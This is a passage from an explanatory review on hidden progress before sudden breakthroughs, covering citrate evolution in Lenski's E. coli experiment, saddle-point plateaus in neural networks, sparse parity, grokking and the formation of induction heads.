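Blount, Borland and Lenski tested this in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008). They revived frozen bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If the chance of gaining the trait had stayed constant, early and late bacteria would have been equally likely to succeed. The trait did not appear in any of 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain or 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later bacteria succeeded significantly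 more often, though still rarely. The team concluded that at least one helpful mutation had arisen by generation 20,000.

Genome sequencing later allowed Lenski's group to divide the process into three stages:

- **Potentiation:** earlier mutations made the trait more likely to evolve or to survive once it had appeared.
- **Actualization:** the cell accidentally copied a stretch of its DNA. The copy placed the citrate transporter gene next to a switch that is active in the presence of oxygen, which gave the cell a weak ability to use citrate.
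- **Refinement:** further mutations, including extra copies of the new arrangement, turned this weak ability into a strong one.

Potentiation was uneven. In the 2018 study, researchers inserted the actualizing mutation into bacteria from throughout the first 31,500 generations. The mutation was slightly beneficial in the ancestor, but other mutations improved growth on glucose much more and would have outcompeted it. In some later bacteria it was harmful. The trait had a good chance of evolving only after further mutations had made the actualizing mutation beneficial again and slower improvement on glucose had reduced the competition.

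Some mutations also changed from useful to harmful. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015) traces changes in an enzyme central to the cell's metabolism. One mutation made the enzyme more active and helped the first weak citrate users survive. After their descendants had become good at using citrate, the same mutation harmed them, and new mutations reduced the enzyme's activity below its original level.

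The hidden progress therefore began at least 11,500 generations, or nearly five years, before the first citrate users appeared. Nobody could have recognised it at the time without already suspecting what it would lead to. The weak citrate users were a much more practical sign, because anyone who tested the cells for growth on citrate could have found them during the last 1,600 or so generations, about eight months, before the flask turned cloudy.

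Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, report that after the breakout, bacteria without the trait survived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations. They lived on glucose and on substances that the citrate users released, but eventually died out.

### A smooth average in the same experiment

Average fitness in the experiment looks nothing like the history of citrate use. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski, in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013), measured it by making evolved bacteria compete with their ancestor. After 50,000 generations, the evolved bacteria were growing about 70 percent faster. The gains became steadily smaller but showed no sign of stopping, and they closely followed a power law:

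w = (1 + bt)ᵃ

Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor, t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Since a is about 0.1, a tenfold increase in time eventually multiplies fitness by only about 1.25. A curve fitted to the first 20,000 generations predicted the remaining 30,000 well. A rival formula, in which fitness levels off at a maximum, predicted too little improvement.

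Elena, Cooper and Lenski showed in 1996 that cell size in one of these populations rose in distinct steps during the first 3,000 generations, as one beneficial mutation after another took over. Averaging the twelve populations blurs such steps because they occur at different times in different populations. Later, many beneficial mutations compete within each flask, so the saddle-point model's assumption of rare mutations no longer holds.

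The fitness curve also leaves out the breakout. The series for the citrate population ends around when the trait appeared, because a new food source makes the competition with the ancestor hard to interpret. The power law therefore forecasts growth on glucose very well, but it can't be used to predict when a population will start to eat something else.

### The dispute over direct selection

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich suspected that citrate use had taken so long to evolve in Lenski's experiment because the experiment hardly selected for it. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection* (2016), they grew *E. coli* with little or no food besides citrate and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The first useful mutations took as few as 12 generations, and the refinements came within 100. The genetic changes were the same kind as in Lenski's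 experiment, and strains without the transporter gene never gained the trait. The team concluded that the trait was rare because of Lenski's experimental conditions, and that its rarity was not evidence of a unique evolutionary event.

Blount and Lenski replied that the experiments were sound but the interpretation was not. Their claim was about a population that received fresh glucose every day, where a weak citrate user had only a small advantage and little time to benefit from it. They had never ruled out that *E. coli* could evolve citrate use quickly under other conditions. They also objected to counting the delay in generations, because starving bacteria can survive for weeks while hardly dividing.

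The replay results hold despite this criticism, because the experiments compared early and late bacteria under the same conditions and found a difference. But Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that the length of the plateau does not measure how hard the trait is to evolve. Citrate use took more than 30,000 generations to evolve when it brought little benefit and about a dozen when survival depended on it. Someone who had watched all twelve flasks for 14 years would have had good reason to expect many more years without citrate use, but a change of medium could have produced it within weeks.

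## Loss plateaus in small neural networks

Unlike a drifting population, a neural network in training nearly always has a slope to follow, but the slope can be so slight that the loss barely moves for a long time. In small networks, researchers can calculate how long such a plateau lasts and watch the weights change during it.

### Why gradient descent slows near a saddle point

A saddle point is a point where the loss is momentarily flat but still falls in at least one direction. Even a network with one input, one hidden unit (a unit between input and output) and one output can have one. Suppose it multiplies the input by a weight v and the result by a weight w, so that overall it multiplies by a = vw. If the correct multiplier is s, the loss is

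L = ½(s − vw)²

The slope of this loss is −w(s − vw) with respect to v and −v(s − vw) with respect to w. Each slope contains the other weight as a factor, so if both weights are zero, both slopes are zero and gradient descent never changes them. From there, increasing both weights together lowers the loss, while increasing one and decreasing the other raises it. The point where both weights are zero is therefore a saddle point, and a network with very small starting weights begins close to it.

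Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how long the network stays there. They assumed that v and w start out equal, which is a reasonable approximation for small random weights, and that the training steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion. Then

da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

where τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, the number that sets the size of each step. While a is far below s, it grows by a fixed percentage per unit of time, like a debt with compound interest. The growth slows again as a approaches s. Integrating the equation gives the time needed to get from a starting value a₀ to a:

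t = (τ/2s) ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

For a = s/2 and a small a₀, this comes to about (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀).

With s = 1, the network reaches half strength after about 3.5τ if it starts from a₀ = 0.001, and after 6.9τ, twice as long, if it starts from a₀ = 0.000001. The rise from 10 to 90 percent takes (τ/2) ln 81, or about 2.2τ, in both cases. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the plateau without changing the speed of the breakout, which makes the breakout look more abrupt on a graph of the whole run.

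Most of the growth in a barely changes the loss. From the smaller starting value, a takes about 4.6τ to grow ten-thousandfold to 0.01, while the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.49. Someone who could measure a directly would see it double every 0.35τ and could predict the breakout well in advance. This makes the wait unlike the memoryless waits of random search on a neutral network.

### A staircase of drops

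A task with many inputs and outputs contains many such relationships. Saxe and colleagues split the task into modes, each of which pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs. The strength s of a mode measures how strongly the two patterns go together in the training data. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the modes, each mode follows the equation above independently of the others. The time to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns the strongest modes first.

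For three modes that all start at 0.000001, the formula gives these times:

| Strength of mode | Reaches 10% | Reaches 90% | Share of the initial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6τ | 2.2τ | 76% |
| 2 | 3.1τ | 4.2τ | 19% |
| 1 | 5.8τ | 8.0τ | 5% |

The loss falls in three steps with plateaus between them. On each plateau, the network has learned the stronger modes and the others are still close to zero, which is again a saddle point. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle learning. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, conjectured that linear networks with very small starting weights follow it throughout training, and proved a theorem about the path between the first two saddles. (A linear network only multiplies and adds, whereas practical networks also apply a nonlinear function at each hidden unit.)

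The formula was reasonably accurate in simulations that broke some of its assumptions. Saxe and colleagues trained networks on 32 items whose 1,000 features came from a branching family tree. Linear networks with small random starting weights and a nonlinear network both followed the predicted curves fairly closely. The researchers cautioned that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

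With random starting weights, the network must first align with the modes. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) found in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* that this happens early in the plateau. When the starting weights are smaller, alignment takes about the same time, but the time before the loss falls grows with the logarithm of 1/a₀. The weights therefore change direction in the first part of such a plateau and mostly change size in the much longer second part.

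Practical training also adds noise, because it estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in experiments that a six-layer linear network still learned in a staircase pattern with this noise, but took longer to learn each mode. The noise along a mode peaked before the network had fully learned it, so the noise carries some information about progress.

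### Greater depth

Depth can make plateaus far longer. If a linear network multiplies its input by L weights in a row, the slope for each weight contains the other L − 1 as factors. Suppose all of them start at the same small value ε. Near the start, each weight w then grows as

dw/dt = s·w^(L−1)/τ

For two layers, the time to reach ordinary size is about (τ/s) ln(1/ε). For three or more, it is about (τ/s) / ((L − 2)ε^(L−2)), which is a power law. With s = 1, the approximate times are:

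| Layers of weights | Weights start at 0.01 | Weights start at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6τ | 6.9τ |
| 3 | 100τ | 1,000τ |
| 4 | 5,000τ | 500,000τ |

The delay comes from multiplying many small weights, so a deep network with larger weights can avoid it. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers on images of handwritten digits. At every depth, they set the starting weights so that the product across all layers was 0.001 for each mode. The number of training steps levelled off as depth increased.

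*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) extended the calculation to networks with smooth nonlinear functions. The first r layers were given small starting weights, and the rest were given weights of ordinary size. The length of the first plateau then depends on r as it does on L in a linear network. As the small starting weights shrink, the plateau lengthens logarithmically if there are two such layers and as a power law if there are three or more. It hardly lengthens if there is only one. Adding layers with ordinary starting weights changes the plateau's length only by a constant factor.

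The theory also predicted plateau lengths well in simulations. For each r from one to six, Rawal and DeWeese used runs at a single starting size to set one unknown constant, and the formula closely matched the escape times at other sizes. However, the theory covers only the first escape and requires the target to have some linear correlation with the inputs. It also gives no staircase during that escape, because in a network with a single output, the target's features grow together and leave the saddle point at the same time.

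Later plateaus in deep nonlinear networks are harder to analyse. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, showed that networks of a certain class stay near later saddle points while their small weights settle into a direction, much as they do when all the weights are near zero. In their experiments, training then moved to another saddle point, and new groups of hidden units became active along the way. No one has yet proved that deeper networks learn this way throughout training.

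### Hidden units that start out interchangeable

A plateau can also arise when several hidden units compute the same thing. Swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged. If two units have the same weights, they also receive the same updates, so gradient descent can never separate them. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, studied this in a network with two hidden units. Some of the network's plateaus lie near settings where the two units duplicate each other and the network can compute only what a network with one hidden unit could.

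In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla analysed a larger version of the problem. They trained a "student" network to imitate a fixed "teacher" network, each with three hidden units. The student's units soon became almost interchangeable, each resembling all three teacher units equally. At a low learning rate, the error then stayed at about 0.02. Eventually each student unit specialised in a different teacher unit, and the error fell towards zero.

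The breakout grew out of differences that were present from the start. Saad and Solla gave the student's units random starting weights whose resemblance to the teacher's units was at most one part in a trillion. The undifferentiated state is unstable, so these tiny differences grew exponentially. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, a 2014 paper, explains that the network leaves the plateau along a direction in which the loss curves downwards. The early specialisation leaves the error unchanged to a first approximation, so it is under way well before it becomes visible in the error.

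The length of this plateau depends on the learning rate and on how different the units are at the start. Halving a low learning rate roughly doubles the number of examples needed to leave the plateau. The differences between units also grow more slowly in networks with more hidden units.

A different optimizer can remove the plateau. In *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, Inoue, Park and Okada found that ordinary gradient descent takes longer to separate the student's units when the teacher's units resemble one another. With natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step for how strongly the weights affect the network's output, no plateau appeared at low learning rates. As with citrate use in bacteria, a long plateau does not prove that a task is intrinsically hard to learn.

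### Sparse parity

Some tasks give almost no reward for a partly correct answer. In the sparse parity problem, the input is a string of n random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd or even. The network has to learn which k bits matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of bits.

The parity of any wrong set of bits matches the label exactly half the time, even if the set includes two of the three correct bits. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 25 examples are almost always enough to identify the right one. The problem is still hard because of the computation required, which grows at least roughly as nᵏ for a broad class of methods that learn from noisy averages over the data, including gradient descent with a little noise.

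In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of small networks on this problem, with up to 30 bits, of which two to four mattered. Given a suitable learning rate, the networks found the right bits within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Almost all types of network showed a long plateau at chance level followed by a rapid drop in error. The exceptions were two types of wide network with an unusual nonlinear function, whose error fell steadily from the start.

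The obvious explanation for the plateaus is that training stumbles around at random until it hits on the right set. Barak and colleagues found several signs that this is wrong:

- Random guessing is memoryless, so some runs should finish very early. In a million runs, none finished in much less than the typical time.
- Runs with the same starting weights took similar times even when they received different random examples.
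- Making a network wider should speed up a random search in proportion, because the network would be trying more guesses in parallel. The actual gains levelled off.

Training instead amplifies a faint signal gradually. Although no partial guess beats chance, the nonlinear function in the hidden units makes the slope of the loss slightly larger, on average, for weights attached to the relevant bits than for the others. In the case that Barak and colleagues analysed, with n bits of which k matter, this gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2). For 50 bits of which three matter, it is about 1/50, ignoring constant factors, and detecting it takes on the order of 50², or 2,500, examples. The error falls only after these small differences have accumulated enough for the relevant weights to dominate.

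The researchers measured the hidden progress by tracking how far the most-changed weight had moved from its starting value. This distance rose steadily while the error stayed flat. It also distinguished real learning from training on random labels, where the error is equally flat. For an idealised network and k of at least three, they proved that as n grows, the error is at least 49 percent for almost all of the training time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

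Sparse parity also falls outside the theory of Rawal and DeWeese, because no single bit correlates with the label. The plateau is long even with starting weights of ordinary size.

### Plateaus in small transformers

Transformers add another possible bottleneck, attention, which lets each position in a sequence draw on information from other positions. To solve a task, a transformer has to learn which positions to attend to.

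Gopalani and Hu studied this mainly with a one-layer transformer that received 16 random numbers. It had to copy the first number, then add each neighbouring pair and give the remainder after dividing by 17. The transformer soon learned to copy the first number, but it got most of the sums wrong. Within about 50 training steps, about 80 percent of its outputs were the same as the next one. Its internal representations of different positions had also come to point in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical direction).

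Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the correct positions rose noticeably. By the end of training that share had risen from almost nothing to about 80 percent. Every step used new examples, so the transformer could not have first memorised a fixed training set, as happens in grokking.

Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention was holding up progress by changing it during training. When they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by ten, the transformer learned faster and repeated itself less. When they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau became much longer. Giving the transformer fully trained attention from the start removed the plateau almost entirely, whereas giving it other fully trained components did not. These results are much stronger evidence that attention was holding up progress than a correlation between attention and loss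 would be. Gopalani and Hu could not explain why the correct attention pattern forms so slowly.

Other tasks produced different partial solutions. When adding numbers of up to four digits, the transformer first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. Copying or reversing a sequence caused only a very brief plateau in the loss, and repeating a single number caused no noticeable plateau. Scoring each output position separately would have revealed some of this early learning without access to the transformer's internals.

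### Practical networks

How much of this applies to a practical network depends partly on its starting weights. Jacot and colleagues showed that a very wide linear network starts near a saddle point only if its starting weights are small enough relative to its width. With larger weights, it starts very close to a solution and far from any saddle point. Its weights then barely change during training, and the usual explanation for a staircase does not apply.

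Stepwise learning can also occur in more realistic networks. Rawal and DeWeese cite experiments in which image-processing networks, including vision transformers, showed staircase-like loss curves. The researchers varied the starting weights or a related setting that controls how much the network's internal features change, so the results do not show that staircases are common under ordinary settings.

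In language models, the clearest parallel comes very early in training. Gopalani and Hu examined Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. The average similarity between their internal representations was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. In a version of OLMo with 7 billion weights, it was 0.93 at step 150 and fell to 0.43 by step 600. This matches the pattern during plateaus in small transformers, but it concerns the start of language learning and is not evidence that advanced skills arrive in the same way.

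Abrupt learning can occur even when the loss curve is smooth. Martin and colleagues showed that when a linear network has a very large number of modes with closely spaced strengths, the steps in the loss merge into a continuous decline. Each mode still stays near zero and then rises quickly, but at any moment some modes are rising while others are still near zero. If language models learn in a similar way, a single skill could appear suddenly while the pretraining loss kept falling smoothly.

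## Grokking and induction heads

In grokking, a network soon answers its training examples correctly but performs badly on unseen ones until much later. Induction heads, small mechanisms that let language models copy patterns from earlier in a text, form during a short stretch of pretraining. In both cases, researchers have examined the inside of the networks and found much of what produces the breakout.

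### The experiment of 2022

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. Dividing 3 by 2 gives 50, because 50 × 2 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 97. The researchers trained a transformer on a random half of the 9,312 possible divisions and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 50 comes after 49.

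The transformer got almost all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. On unseen examples, it showed very little sign of learning until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. The loss on unseen examples rose for most of the first 100,000 steps, which would normally be a good reason to stop training.

Grokking looks more abrupt on the published graph than it was, because the horizontal axis is logarithmic. The distance from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps is the same as from 100 to 1,000, so the improvement could have taken up to nine tenths of the training steps. It did come after a long delay, but "sudden" is a poor description of it.

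The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. In a related task, the transformer had to combine two reorderings of five objects. When the training set contained 25 to 30 percent of the possible examples, removing one percentage point raised the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. Removing five points would multiply the time by about five to eight. The time to fit the training examples hardly changed.

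### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless keeping it large lowers the loss. The network generalised after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training examples), each of which was a single step.

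The algorithm works like a clock with 113 hours. To add 50 to 100, the hand moves 100 places from zero and then 50 more. It passes zero once and stops at 37, which is 150 − 113. It ends on the remainder because a full turn brings it back to where it started.

The network represents the position of the hand by a sine and a cosine. For an input a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far the hand turns for each unit. It then combines the two inputs using a standard identity:

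cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A similar identity gives the sine. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c))

which has its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

With a single value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, because eight steps bring the hand almost back to its starting point. The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

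Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by removing parts of it. Without these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they instead removed all the other frequencies from its output, its loss fell by 70 percent. Four more networks with different random starting weights learned the same algorithm, but with different frequencies.

### What changed while the test score was flat

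Knowing the algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to build progress measures, which are quantities read from inside a network that change steadily while the headline score is flat. They mainly used two:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the circular algorithm becomes good enough to work by itself.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when those five frequencies are missing. It rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm instead of memorised answers.

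These measures divided the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen examples | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network was replacing memorised answers to the training examples with an algorithm that computed them. Its training loss stayed flat because both methods worked on those examples. Its test loss stayed high, most likely because the memorised part still pushed it towards wrong answers on unseen pairs. The breakout came during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised part.

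This is a very clear case of hidden progress, but the two measures could be calculated only in hindsight, because they depend on which frequencies the finished network uses, and these differ from run to run. The sum of the squared weights can be calculated without knowing the frequencies, and it fell smoothly during circuit formation. But it does not show which skill is forming, and Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the breakout would come.

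### Why generalisation comes late

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to competition between two internal mechanisms, or circuits, one that memorises the training examples and one that generalises. Weight decay favours whichever circuit produces confident answers with smaller weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while a generalising circuit can handle new examples unchanged. Above a critical dataset size, the generalising circuit therefore needs smaller weights to be equally confident. If it is also slower to learn, the network memorises first and switches later.

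This theory predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise. Varma and colleagues took transformers that had learned modular addition perfectly and continued training them on only part of the same data. When that part was small enough, accuracy on unseen examples fell almost to zero, a reversal they call ungrokking. As they had predicted, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the dataset size at which this happened. They also trained 200 networks with dataset sizes just above their estimate of the critical size. At least six clearly settled at partial accuracy, as expected when the two circuits are evenly matched.

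The theory can't be complete, however, because grokking also occurs without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their best-known run. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent may itself have a weaker bias toward efficient circuits.

Another explanation concerns the size of the starting weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, argue that networks generalise best when the overall size of their weights is within a certain range. Many settings with larger weights fit the training examples equally well, so a network that starts with large weights soon reaches one of them and has little reason to leave. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights. If γ is the rate of decay, w₀ the starting size and w_c the size at which the network generalises, the wait is about

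t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the time to generalise. In tests on modular addition, this time was roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay over about two orders of magnitude.

Liu and colleagues could also create and remove grokking. Networks that learn to recognise handwritten digits do not usually grok, but one did when the researchers cut its training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged its starting weights. When they trained a transformer on modular addition with smaller starting weights and held the weights' overall size constant, accuracy on the training and unseen examples rose almost together.

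In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked even though the overall size of its weights increased, so neither weight decay nor shrinking weights can explain this case.

One explanation of grokking is a late shift to feature learning. On this account, the network is "lazy" at first, meaning that it fits the training examples by recombining the more or less random features it started with, while its internal representations barely change. These features suit the task badly, so the network does poorly on new examples. Later it learns useful features and generalises.

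To test this, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by an adjustable constant. When the constant is large, tiny changes to the weights can fit the training examples and the network remains lazy for longer, whereas a small constant forces the network to change its features early. Reducing this constant alone eliminated grokking in the kind of transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. It also removed the delay that Liu and colleagues had created with handwritten digits, without changing the starting weights.

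The three explanations overlap more than they conflict. Large starting weights are one way to make a network lazy, and weight decay may help push it out of that state. Kumar and colleagues' account of the delay is probably the most general, since it covers cases with no weight decay. But it doesn't obviously explain why a network would go back to memorising on a smaller dataset, which Varma and colleagues predicted in advance. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of weight size as unclear.

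In all three accounts, the length of the delay depends on the developer's choices. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) goes further and treats grokking as a special case of poor initialisation, meaning badly chosen starting conditions.

### Dependence on small datasets and regularisation

Grokking requires a dataset small enough to memorise but large enough to reveal the rule. In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, networks trained on 10 or 20 percent of the pairs did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. Those trained on 30 to 50 percent grokked, and those trained on 60 percent or more generalised without a delay.

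The number of examples may matter more than the percentage. With a modulus of 401 instead of 113, 30 percent of the pairs is about 48,000 examples instead of 3,800. The network then generalised immediately at all six strengths of weight decay that the researchers tried. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a similar trend across models of different sizes. As the modulus increased, the range of sizes that consistently grokked became narrower. At moduli of 193, 197 and 199, none of the sizes tested showed a delay in all ten runs.

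The evidence is more mixed on regularisation, which is any technique, including weight decay, that discourages a network from simply memorising. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation, but some of their networks grokked when they replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Power and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues observed grokking with no explicit regularisation. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) notes that without weight decay the transition tends to be much later and less sharp. So weight decay is not necessary, but it often determines whether grokking happens within a practical amount of training.

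Grokking does not require a neural network. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. They suggest it may be possible wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

### Delays in language-model pretraining

The original form of grokking is unlikely in pretraining, because large language models usually see most of their training text only about once, rather than memorising a small dataset over thousands of passes. Two recent papers report something similar to grokking on a smaller scale, though the evidence is weaker than for modular arithmetic.

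Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They grouped training texts by when the model's loss on them settled at a low value, then matched each group with similar test questions on mathematics, coding, common sense or science. Accuracy on the questions rose after the loss on the matching texts had settled, and the delay was longer for texts that the model learned later. The rise came at different times for different groups, and the researchers found no single moment at which the whole model began to generalise.

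In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for any input. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, the routes that related texts took through the experts kept becoming more alike. The similarity of these routes and the smoothness of each route from layer to layer both tracked test accuracy, with absolute correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, while the training loss tracked it poorly. These two routing measures could be useful progress measures because researchers can use them without knowing the final algorithm.

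However, the correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, and two quantities that each drift in one direction during training easily correlate. The delayed leaps are also partly a product of the method, because Li and colleagues grouped test questions by the step from which the model consistently answered them correctly. Each group's accuracy therefore necessarily rises at that step.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) raise two further objections. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the results may not reflect pretraining alone. They also defined grokking by training loss, without comparing seen and unseen examples of the same kind.

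Muckatira and colleagues tested small language models on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model was correct if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The researchers grouped the pairs by whether the key phrase, such as "this sketch", had appeared word for word in the training text. For five types of grammar, the models reached 80 percent accuracy on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 training steps before they reached it on the unfamiliar ones. A sixth type showed no lag. The overall training loss fell smoothly throughout.

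Such a lag is much milder than the thousandfold delay in modular division. Muckatira and colleagues had also selected, from 67 candidates, types of grammar for which a delay would be measurable. Random groups of the same sizes did not reproduce the lags, so group size cannot explain them. But phrases that appear in web text may also contain more common words, and could be easier for that reason. The clearer result is that individual grammatical skills can develop at different times even when the loss curve is smooth, as the separate modes of a linear network can.

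### How an induction head copies text

Suppose a news article introduces a surgeon called Ilse Brandt and later mentions "Ilse" again. A reader would expect "Brandt" to come next, even without having heard of the surgeon. A language model can make the same prediction with an induction head, which is a type of attention head. (Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which work independently.) The general rule is that if A was followed by B earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, B is likely to come next.

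This takes two steps. At the second "Ilse", the model has to find the word that came after the first one. But the model's initial representation of "Brandt" contains no information about its neighbours, so a search for "Ilse" would find only the earlier "Ilse".

A previous-token head in an earlier layer solves this problem. At every position, it copies in information about the token just before, so the representation of "Brandt" also includes that "Ilse" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head searches for a position whose previous token was "Ilse", finds "Brandt" and raises the probability of that word. Because the search uses the previous-token head's output, the mechanism normally needs at least two layers.

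Induction heads are one source of in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use new information in its input without changing its weights. They work on names and even random sequences that the model has never seen, so they do not depend on memorised text.

### An abrupt change early in pretraining

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads form in a narrow window of training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th, since a model that makes good use of what it has read should do better on the later token. This advantage grew sharply in the same window, and the training loss showed a bump. The change occurred in models of many sizes, but not in models with only one layer.

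The training schedule does not explain the timing, since the window did not coincide with a planned change in learning rate or weight decay. Some small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change. As expected, the models became better at predicting a token that repeated an earlier sequence, and worse when a familiar token was followed by something different from before.

Olsson and colleagues also tested the connection by modifying the architecture so that a head could easily use information about the previous token, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then went through the change too, and two-layer models did so earlier. When the researchers disabled the induction heads in small, trained attention-only models, much of the in-context learning disappeared. This is strong evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in these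 small models. For larger models, the evidence is mostly that the two appear together, and other mechanisms may contribute.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows the plateau before the change more closely, in small transformers. A network had to give an item one of five labels, using two labelled examples in its input. It first learned to pick at random between the two labels in its input, which should be right about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for guessing among all five. Then its loss fell suddenly and its accuracy rose to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed. Blocking the direct effect of the first-layer heads on the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. These heads contributed by supplying information to the induction heads in the second layer.

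The length of the wait depends on the task as well as the network. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer and found that the time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the input length would make the wait about four times as long. They also found that only three independent directions of change in the weights account for the head's emergence.

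In a modern language model, the episode ends very early in training. A window of 2.5 billion tokens is 0.025 percent of a 10-trillion-token run.

### Abrupt acquisition of syntax

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a comparable change in masked language models, which learn by filling in missing words. Some attention heads in these models come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. This specialisation appeared in a brief window of pretraining, as the loss fell steeply. The models then improved on tests of grammar.

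When the researchers changed the training to discourage this specialisation, the models failed to develop normal grammatical ability. The specialised heads are therefore a precursor, an internal structure that forms before an ability and is needed for it. But discouraging them only briefly, early in training, improved the final model. Chen and colleagues concluded that the heads compete with other useful ways of predicting words, so forming a precursor sooner is not always better.

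### Gradual mechanisms and abrupt scores

A steady change inside a network can produce an abrupt change in its answers. Suppose that, on an unseen example, a generalising circuit adds g to the score of the correct answer while a memorising circuit adds m to the score of one wrong answer. Ignoring all other answers, the probability of the correct one is

1/(1 + e^(m − g))

Let g rise steadily from 0 to 10 while m falls steadily from 10 to 0:

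| Share of the change completed | g | m | Probability of the correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 0.2% | 6.0 |
| 40% | 4 | 6 | 12% | 2.1 |
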